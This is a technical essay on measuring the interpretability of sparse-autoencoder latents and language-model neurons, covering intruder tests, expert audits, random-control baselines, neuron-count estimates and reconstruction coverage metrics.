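Scoring a latent without a label keeps the labeller's mistakes out of the score. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) does this with an "intruder" test. A person or language model sees five excerpts, four that activate a latent at similar strength and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small open model, Paulo and Belrose averaged 65%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of about 0.84 with theirs. Replacing the language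 model with a small text-embedding model lowered the correlation to 0.48.

A count based on the intruder test still needs a pass mark. About a third of the 56 latents scored over 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. The same answers would therefore give about 19 interpretable latents at a pass mark of 80% and about 48 at 30%.

The test also showed that a latent's meaning can vary with how strongly it activates. In another version, all five excerpts activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. If a latent only indicated whether one concept was present, strong and weak activations should look alike, and the rate should be near chance, or 20%. A label based on the strongest activations may be wrong about the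 weak ones.

Paulo and Belrose call a latent interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp what it means and so tell text that activates it from text that doesn't. This reasonable definition doesn't require the meaning to fit into a sentence. But meeting it shows only that the activating excerpts have something recognizable in common. Searching a dictionary for latents about deception, for example, still requires accurate labels.

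### Three experts and 16,384 latents

*DECODE* offers the most direct comparison of scores with expert judgment. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built an interface for diagnosing why interpretation fails and had three interpretability researchers use it on a complete dictionary of 16,384 latents, from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each latent came with 20 activating excerpts and three labels from different language models, and each label had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. (The embedding score compares the label with excerpts by turning both into vectors.)

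The experts first looked for pairs of latents that split a concept arbitrarily. They then judged whether the labels of the remaining latents were faithful. When a latent's labels were unfaithful, they decided what had gone wrong. They called the latent "noisy" if its excerpts had no coherent pattern. Otherwise, the labels had missed a pattern either on the surface, such as a shared prefix, or in the context, such as a topic.

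Each expert worked for about two hours and could inspect only a tiny part of the dictionary. A classifier trained on their decisions assigned the remaining latents. The table gives the final totals, with the number each expert assigned by hand in brackets.

| Final category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Noisy | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
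| Labels miss a surface pattern | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Labels miss the context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Arbitrary split | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

By these totals, between 45% and 51% of the dictionary is well explained. The classifier assigned more than 99% of the latents in that category, so the totals are extrapolations from 88, 85 and 106 latents.

To judge the results, one of the authors and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the 233 latents that at least one expert had assigned by hand. The author, who could read the model's reasons, made the final decision. Kim and colleagues then compared the experts with a rule that used only scores and similarity between latents. The rule classified 58% of the noisy latents as well explained and only 10% as noisy. Across sessions, the experts identified 67% to 87% of the noisy latents but recognized only 55% to 75% of the well-explained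 ones, compared with 84% for the rule. The experts were stricter than the author, but the rule was too lenient, and a count based on it would have included many latents with no coherent pattern.

The 58% figure needs some care because the rule's default cut-off was an average score of 0.35, on tests where guessing gives 0.5. A stricter cut-off would presumably have let through fewer noisy latents but rejected more good ones. The interface also steered the experts towards ambiguous latents, so the 233 are harder than average. The reference labels are one author's reading, made with a language model's help, rather than a known truth.

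The classifier was the weakest part. On a measure that weights all five categories equally and gives 1 for perfect agreement with the reference labels, the experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. When the two were combined, the individual experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, barely above the rule's 0.36. Pooling the three experts' judgments raised the score to 0.62, mostly because their own decisions then replaced the classifier's on these latents. The similar totals for well-explained latents are therefore weak evidence that the experts would agree on which latents are well explained.

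The table helps test the reply that labellers are to blame. Of the latents that are either noisy or badly labelled, 10% to 16% have a pattern that the labels missed. If a perfect labeller labelled all of these correctly, the share of well-explained latents would rise to between 53% and 56%. The labels were at fault more often among the latents that the experts assigned by hand, in 20 of 81 cases. Better labels would help, but all three experts traced most failures to the dictionary itself.

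An expert found some failures only by comparing two latents. In one case, a latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. Each label was faithful, so scoring either latent alone would not have revealed the arbitrary boundary between them.

Labels can also influence the people who check them. One expert read the summary of the labels before the excerpts and later changed the ratings of three latents to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. The two experts who read the excerpts first showed no such effect.

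### Agents that test labels by experiment

A labeller that can run experiments doesn't have to rely on a fixed set of excerpts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to its label and revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded. Recent systems use an AI agent to investigate at greater length. *SAGE* (2025), for example, has a language model propose several hypotheses about a latent, test them, and check for gaps and contradictions before choosing a label.

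Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have their agent write 12 texts that should activate the latent if a hypothesis is right and 12 similar texts that should not. These controls address the main weakness of random negatives because the agent can include near misses. The agent's tests showed that one latent responded mainly to informal French, though the ordinary labeller had described it as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. For another latent, hypotheses about computer code and about scientific writing did about equally well, so the system reported that the latent had more than one meaning.

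On seven measures combined, one of the agent's revised labels beat the original for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are less impressive than they look because the agent could produce up to four revised labels. If four revised labels were only as good as the original, one of them would still come first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence than these rates that experiments can correct a label.

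Kim and colleagues point out that in such systems a language model still makes the final judgment, so its errors may go unnoticed. The agent also writes its own test texts, so it will not test for French unless it generates that hypothesis. One safeguard is to have a separate evaluator run the final test, as in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026). There, an agent starts from a concept and searches for the matching latent by writing texts and observing which latents respond. It submits one latent, which the evaluator tests on texts the agent has never seen and by steering the model with it. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) also tests how a latent affects the model's output. It changes the latent's activity while the model is writing and revises its hypothesis if the output doesn't change as expected.

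## Scores that random controls also reach

If 80% of a dictionary's latents pass an interpretability test, that means little until someone runs the same test where nothing has been learned, a comparison called a null control. If 75% pass there too, the score mostly reflects something other than learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

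### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each of several Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first version was the trained model, and the second was the model before its first training step. The third and fourth replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance; one also replaced the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), and the other kept them. The fifth kept the trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so its input had no stable relation to the text.

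For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the version with noisy input scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and randomized versions. The interpretability scores did differ between them in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in a one-layer transformer. But the gap narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem because the best-known feature counts come from large models.

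A random transformer can have interpretable latents because it still gives each token its own fixed vector, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. A latent that fires only on the token "Tuesday" then has a simple and accurate label. Heap and colleagues show with a toy model how such structure survives random weights. Suppose the input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

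$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

An SAE can still find the same sparse features, though their directions have changed. In further tests, small random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

The labels in this experiment may well be correct, and the latents can describe real properties of the text. The result undermines only the step from a passing label to something the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs miss what trained models learn, and they found a difference that the scores had hidden. For each latent, they calculated the share $p_v$ of its activity that fell on each token $v$ in its strongest excerpts, and then the entropy of those shares:

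$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on 20 different tokens has an entropy of about 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. Entropy tended to be lower in randomized models, so their latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since the version with noisy input had high entropy without any pattern. Still, two dictionaries with similar average scores can evidently contain quite different kinds of concepts.

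### Recovering features that are known in advance

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because researchers can check the latents against the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of SAE on them. In one setting, a few features were common and many were rare. There, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which has a learned threshold for each latent) explained about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK recovered 43%.

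On a real model, a researcher could measure the 71% but not the recovery rate. The two can differ this much presumably because a few common features account for most of the variation. The features in this test also occurred independently of one another, which Korznikov and colleagues consider an easier case than real data.

The recovery rates probably depend heavily on the data and training settings. On the more realistic artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, Korznikov and colleagues again found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. But *SynthSAEBench* had found that Matryoshka latents matched the true features best. The two tests measured the match differently, but the reversal is still a reason not to treat 9% or 43% as a fixed property of a design.

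### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. This asks whether the SAE's own learning improves the scores, whereas Heap and colleagues had asked whether the model's learning does. The main tests used dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and the team repeated some of them on Llama 3 8B. There were three controls:

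- *Frozen decoder:* the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Frozen encoder:* a fixed random projection determines each latent's activation pattern, and the decoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The best control came close to the fully trained SAE on all three main measures. It scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. On probing, which tests how well a single latent detects a known concept such as a profession, it scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether swapping latent values between two inputs can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there, it scored 0.73 against 0.72.

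Each pair uses the control that did best on that measure, and no single control matched the trained SAE on every measure. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160.

| Dictionary | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
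| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The editing results for Llama provide little evidence about the controls, because even the fully trained dictionary scores barely higher than an edit that did nothing would. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others unchanged, so doing nothing would score about 0.5.

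"Match" is also too strong a word for some of the other comparisons. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three training runs per dictionary, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the rest.

These measures are fairly imprecise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one unchanged SAE for the same layer of Gemma five times, varying only the test's random seed. For single-latent probing, a difference between two scores had to be at least 0.035 to be reliable, so a gap of 0.03 could be noise. For interpretability the threshold was 0.016, but that test sampled 1,000 latents and Korznikov and colleagues sampled only 200, so their scores are probably noisier. Probing with five latents is more precise, with a threshold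 of 0.012, and on that test the trained BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma had a clearer advantage, scoring 0.849 against 0.797 for its best control.

### How much the soft-frozen control can learn

The soft-frozen dictionary, the control that did best on editing, isn't fully random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of its 73,728 starting directions lies within the permitted distance of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. Its latents can therefore almost never point straight at a feature, and they conclude that the dictionary must score well by combining nearly fixed random directions.

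But a bound of 0.8 leaves considerable room to learn. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a latent's starting direction and $\mathbf{y}$ a feature's direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the latent to

$$\mathbf{w} = 0.8\,\mathbf{u} + 0.6\,\mathbf{y}$$

which still has a similarity of 0.8 with its start but now has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. The latent can therefore become nearly thirty times as well aligned with the feature as a typical random direction. The encoder can also learn freely when each latent should fire.

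Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter bound of 0.95. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. By the same calculation, even this bound allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature. These results show that good scores don't require latents that point straight at features, though they may still require some learning.

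The frozen encoder is a stricter control because training cannot change its latents' activation patterns. Roughly 30% of its latents still had interpretability scores above 0.7. The underlying language model is still trained, which helps explain this result. If the model gives similar activations to similar pieces of text, a latent that fires only on extreme values along a random direction will often pick out text with something in common. A large dictionary also makes it more likely that some latent will match a given concept by chance, which raises probing scores because the test picks the best latent for each concept.

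### Where learning makes a clearer difference

*SAEBench* repeated the comparison between trained and untrained transformers with a wider set of tests, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of a trained and an untrained Pythia-1B. The SAEs for the trained model did significantly better on most measures, especially probing and removing unwanted correlations from a classifier, but scored only slightly higher on interpretability. The score researchers use to count interpretable latents was therefore among the worst at distinguishing a trained model from an untrained one.

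On one test, targeted probe perturbation, the SAEs for the untrained model scored higher than those for the trained model. The test switches off the latents for one concept and checks whether the classifier for that concept loses more accuracy than classifiers for other concepts. The team warned that these scores are hard to compare across models because classifiers for the untrained model start with lower accuracy. Chanin later found that the score can fall as an SAE trains, and advised against using it at all. The untrained model's higher score is therefore weak evidence against SAEs.

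Random features can also be useful without being good units to count. Probes that read activations directly, without an SAE, were 94% accurate on the trained Pythia-1B and 84% accurate on the untrained one. In *SAE-Audit*'s (2026) study of clinical trials, a random dictionary held much of the same information as an SAE, but its individual directions matched people's concepts less well. A probe using SAE latents predicted whether a trial would be completed only 1.8 percentage points more accurately than one using the random dictionary, with an uncertainty range from −1.2 to +4.9. The single SAE latents that best matched each named attribute of a trial had an average F1 score of about 0.40, compared with 0.22 for the best-matching random directions.

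On some tasks, trained SAEs outperform random controls by a large margin. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to find matching items in areas such as formal mathematics and biomedical terminology. An SAE with 131,072 latents significantly outperformed a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons. In formal mathematics, its score was 0.10 to 0.55 higher, on a scale where 1 means the right match always ranks first and 0.5 means it always ranks second. The researchers had decided in advance what result would make them give up their claim, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison chosen afterwards.

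Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that random networks score unusually well on language because many of its concepts correspond to rare words. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not appear as a rare symbol in the text of a game.

Random controls can also be used without labels or tasks. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measured how unevenly a dictionary's directions cover the space of activations. For the small model SmolLM2-135M, coverage was more uneven than the theoretical minimum at all ten layers tested, while for a randomly initialized copy it was almost exactly at the minimum. The dictionary's geometry therefore reflected the model's training, at least in this pair of models.

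### Correcting a count for chance

The simplest correction is to count the latents that pass in a control and subtract them. If $C(m,t)$ is the raw count, as before, and $C_0(m,t)$ is the count in a control of the same size, the excess is

$$E = C(m,t) - C_0(m,t)$$

This is how many more latents pass than in the control. It can be too low as an estimate of how many latents reflect learning, because some of those would have passed by chance anyway. Suppose that latents which reflect learning always pass, and the others pass at the control's rate $q$. If a share $p$ of all $n$ live latents passes, the number that reflect learning is

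$$n\,\frac{p - q}{1 - q}$$

In this illustration, which is not a published result, a dictionary has 73,728 live latents and an assumed 90% of them pass at a threshold of 0.7, giving a raw count of about 66,400. The pass rate for the frozen encoder is the real figure of about 30%, and the rate for the soft-frozen decoder is assumed to be 85%.

| Control | Pass in the control | Excess | Estimate if learned latents always pass |
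|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder (30%) | 22,100 | 44,200 | 63,200 |
| Soft-frozen decoder (85%, invented) | 62,700 | 3,700 | 24,600 |

The corrected count for the same dictionary ranges from 3,700 to 63,200, depending mostly on the choice of control. Subtracting the soft-frozen count removes latents that did learn something, so it probably corrects too much. The frozen encoder is closer to a true null for the SAE, but some of its latents pass because of what the language model learned. Correcting for that would require an untrained transformer. With 200 latents scored in each dictionary, the excess of 44,200 also has a sampling margin of error of about 5,600 either way.

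Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three controls on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each measure separately. Doing this for a feature count would at least show how much of the total a weaker procedure could also produce.

Subtracting the control's score still doesn't account for what the latents represent. If 90% of latents pass in both a trained transformer and an untrained one, the excess is zero, even if the trained transformer has latents for legal arguments and the untrained one has only latents for single tokens. Researchers could count only passing latents whose entropy exceeds some minimum, but the count would then depend on another cut-off they chose.

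## How neurons were recounted when the criterion changed

A trained model has a fixed number of neurons, while researchers can always train a larger dictionary. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total. In 2023, fewer than 1% of them had labels that scored well. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in a newer model have one main function when positive and negative activity are considered separately. Neither figure depends on dictionary size, so the difference must come from the criterion, the tools or the model.

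### Concept detectors in image networks

Counts of interpretable neurons are older than language-model interpretability. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted concept detectors in image-recognition networks. They used a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with more than a thousand concepts, from colours to objects. For each neuron, they took the 0.5% of image locations where it was most active and compared that area $M$ with the area $L$ that showed a given concept:

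$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

A neuron counted as a detector if this overlap exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold. If a concept also covers 0.5% of locations, the neuron passes when about 8% of its area falls on the concept, though chance alone would put only 0.5% there.

Bau and colleagues then counted the distinct concepts the neurons detected rather than the neurons themselves, and called the result the number of "unique detectors". Two neurons that detect lamps therefore add one to the total, so the count avoids the repeated labels that McCann later found among latents. But a neuron adds nothing if its concept is missing from the image collection. Changing the 0.04 threshold changed the totals but not the networks' ranking.

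Their most important experiment changed the neurons without changing what the network could do. They took the 256 neurons in one layer of AlexNet, an early image network, and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of those neurons by rotating the space of activations. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, one that detects cats and one that detects cars. After a 45-degree rotation, the first new unit outputs (cat + car)/√2 and the second outputs (car − cat)/√2. Neither unit detects only cats or only cars, but anyone can recover the original values by adding and subtracting.

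The next layer can undo the rotation in the same way, so the rotated network gives exactly the same answers. Yet the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the researchers reset and retrained the top layers, which improved about as much on the rotated activations as on the original ones.

Bau and colleagues concluded that a network's ability to tell images apart neither guarantees interpretability nor requires it, so researchers have to measure interpretability separately. The experiment also supports studying neurons. If concepts lay equally along every direction, the rotation would have left the count about the same, so the original neurons evidently matched concepts better than other directions did, at least in this layer.

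### The low count of 2023

OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and found over 1,000, about 0.3% of the total, whose labels scored at least 0.8. The "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. Other figures from the same project are higher. With the same threshold, the group that Huang and colleagues sampled contained about 0.6% of the neurons. Cammarata, who started the project, now puts the share at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

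OpenAI's criterion was whether a short label, written from the text that activates a neuron, accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. The criterion did not cover weaker activity or the neuron's effect on the model's output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which would get the same label whether it causes the model to capitalize the next word or helps it count sentences.

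A low score could also result from a poor label, since GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. When Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons with high-scoring labels, they found little or no causal effect on how the model handled the labelled concepts, so a high score did not show that the model used the neuron for that concept.

### The estimate of 90%

Neurons in many recent models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" as separate units. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A neuron that responded to dogs at one pole and tax law at the other would count as two successes. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, but each of those neurons could still have two unrelated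 jobs.

A neuron's main job may have "small related offshoots". Cammarata followed one neuron through training. It first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A labeller who saw only the finished neuron might call this an arbitrary mixture, while Cammarata calls it recursive generalization and counts it as one job. Cammarata now similarly attributes the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts to a V shape that both share.

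Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends heavily on where the researcher cuts off weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also activates weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Cammarata doubts that a single score is very important, but kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without a number.

### Strong activations and what they do

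Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who like Cammarata work at the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few experts. They consider neurons interpretable if only a few matter at a time, each has a small number of functions that a short description can capture, and that description predicts the neuron's behaviour.

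To test the first condition, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. This gives a causal reason to focus on strong activations, which OpenAI's 2023 scores had also favoured.

However, an average rise in loss can hide much larger rises on a few tokens. If the original loss were 2 per token, the average rise would be 0.058. A rise of that size on every token would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6%. If the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the probability of the correct token there would fall by a factor of about 330.

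For the second condition, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single function or one that dominated causally. Their examples include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second function involving tornadoes. Such a neuron can meet the criterion even though it has more than one meaning, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic.

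A judge that read only the descriptions could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. As with latents, the descriptions would be much less precise on ordinary text. If a neuron fired in 1% of passages, it would fire in only about 16% of those the judge picked at this accuracy.

Two further tests were harder. When a neuron was switched off, activity simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions also let the researchers write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They would be unlikely to achieve this with labels that only fitted a few existing excerpts.

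### Judging a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel writer John. The neuron has one meaning when judged by its output, but it combines two unrelated topics when judged by the text that activates it, and its automated label does not mention John.

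This criterion favours neurons because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activity, so its output is consistent by design. The vector could still blend unrelated concepts, so it is informative that Shone and Dunlap saw two at once in only about 1% or fewer of their sampled cases. But that figure doesn't measure whether anyone can say when a neuron will fire, which is necessary for monitoring. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

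In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. They did not require the neurons to have meanings. Their main task was grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice almost perfectly, roughly the same as the number of SAE latents needed.

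Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of an MLP's output, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons, much as each rotated unit in AlexNet mixed the original units. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. The result covers simple template sentences, and a circuit can be small even if nobody can explain what its parts do. On a second task, though, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for recognizable steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons.

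### Critics' responses

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

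Hilton's figure is at least 9,000 times smaller than Cammarata's, but both could be right, because someone could know the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still understand very little of how they work together. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations matter most in unfamiliar situations and should be tested on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A useful explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

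*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity test left the one expert that processes every token untouched. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

They then tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. In all four families of ordinary (non-MoE) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

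| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest model is the cleanest by that measure, but explaining one of its predictions would require reading about twenty times as many neurons.

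### Better understanding or a new yardstick

Some of the change since 2023 is progress by any criterion, because researchers corrected something they had got wrong about a model. Arora and colleagues found and corrected a flaw in earlier comparisons. Cammarata found that some seemingly unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron occur where the next word is "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it used only earlier text.

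Other gains come from changes to the models. When Cammarata retrained an early image network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. The new network is easier to understand, which is valuable, but the old one's last layer is as hard to interpret as before. *The Expert Strikes Back* compares twelve language models and finds that units in mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs tend to respond to one concept at a time, especially when the model uses fewer experts at once. Part of this selectivity may come from sorting tokens into groups. In two MoE models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the model's own router, and the neurons looked almost as selective.

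The "John" neuron went from two topics to one concept because the criterion changed, without any change in the model. The new criterion may well be better, because "adds John" describes something the neuron does that the old label missed. But a better criterion improves understanding only as far as it reveals such things, and the jump from 0.3% to 90% does not measure how many it has revealed. A lenient judge may also find a common thread between almost any two topics. Bau and colleagues' rotation can be used to check for this. If the same judge also finds one main job in most random mixtures of neurons, the high share is weak evidence about the neurons themselves.

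A fair comparison would score both GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B with the 2023 and 2026 methods, counting whole neurons each time. If GPT-2 XL's share of interpretable neurons rose sharply under the 2026 method, the criterion and tools would account for much of the change. If it stayed low, the change would be due mostly to differences between the models. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

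Even a firm 90% would not settle whether the older feature counts were right, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest dictionaries describe the residual stream, not MLP neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, most neurons could be legible while the residual stream held far more features than it has dimensions.

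Once nearly all neurons passed the criterion, a count of interpretable neurons would also mostly reflect the model's size. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so if 90% were interpretable in both, the larger model would have 36 times as many interpretable neurons.

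## How much of the model the latents cover

Larger dictionaries cover more of a model, so the fourth premise is partly true. But coverage grows much more slowly than the number of latents, and part of what a dictionary leaves out hardly shrinks as the dictionary grows. Researchers can measure coverage directly instead of inferring it from a count, though every measure described below can improve without anyone understanding the model better.

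### Explained variance and loss recovered

The simplest measure, explained variance, compares an SAE's error with the error of a constant guess. If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation vector, then

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

where the sums run over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and always guessing the average scores 0%. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65% for all three of their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, so as much as a third of the variation may lie outside anything the latents describe.

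Explained variance treats all variation alike, including variation that has no effect on the model's output. Researchers therefore also run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They usually report the result as loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{intact}}}$$

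Here $H_{\text{intact}}$ is the loss of the unchanged model, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and $H_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the activations set to zero.

Suppose these losses are 3.0, 3.3 and 12.0. The SAE then recovers 8.7 of a possible 9.0, or 97%. But even a poor reconstruction would recover most of the loss, because setting a whole layer's activations to zero damages the model so badly. A milder baseline lowers the score. If replacing the activations with their average gave a loss of 6.0, the same SAE would recover 2.7 of 3.0, or 90%.

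A rise of 0.3 is also large compared with the reduction in loss from extra training, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an exponent chosen for illustration), a 10% higher loss would correspond to dividing compute by $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. The model with the SAE inserted would then predict text only as well as one trained with about 15% of the compute.

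In 2024, Gao and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents into GPT-4. Loss recovered was 98.2%, but the predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute comparison because loss recovered can be high even when an SAE explains the model's behaviour very poorly.

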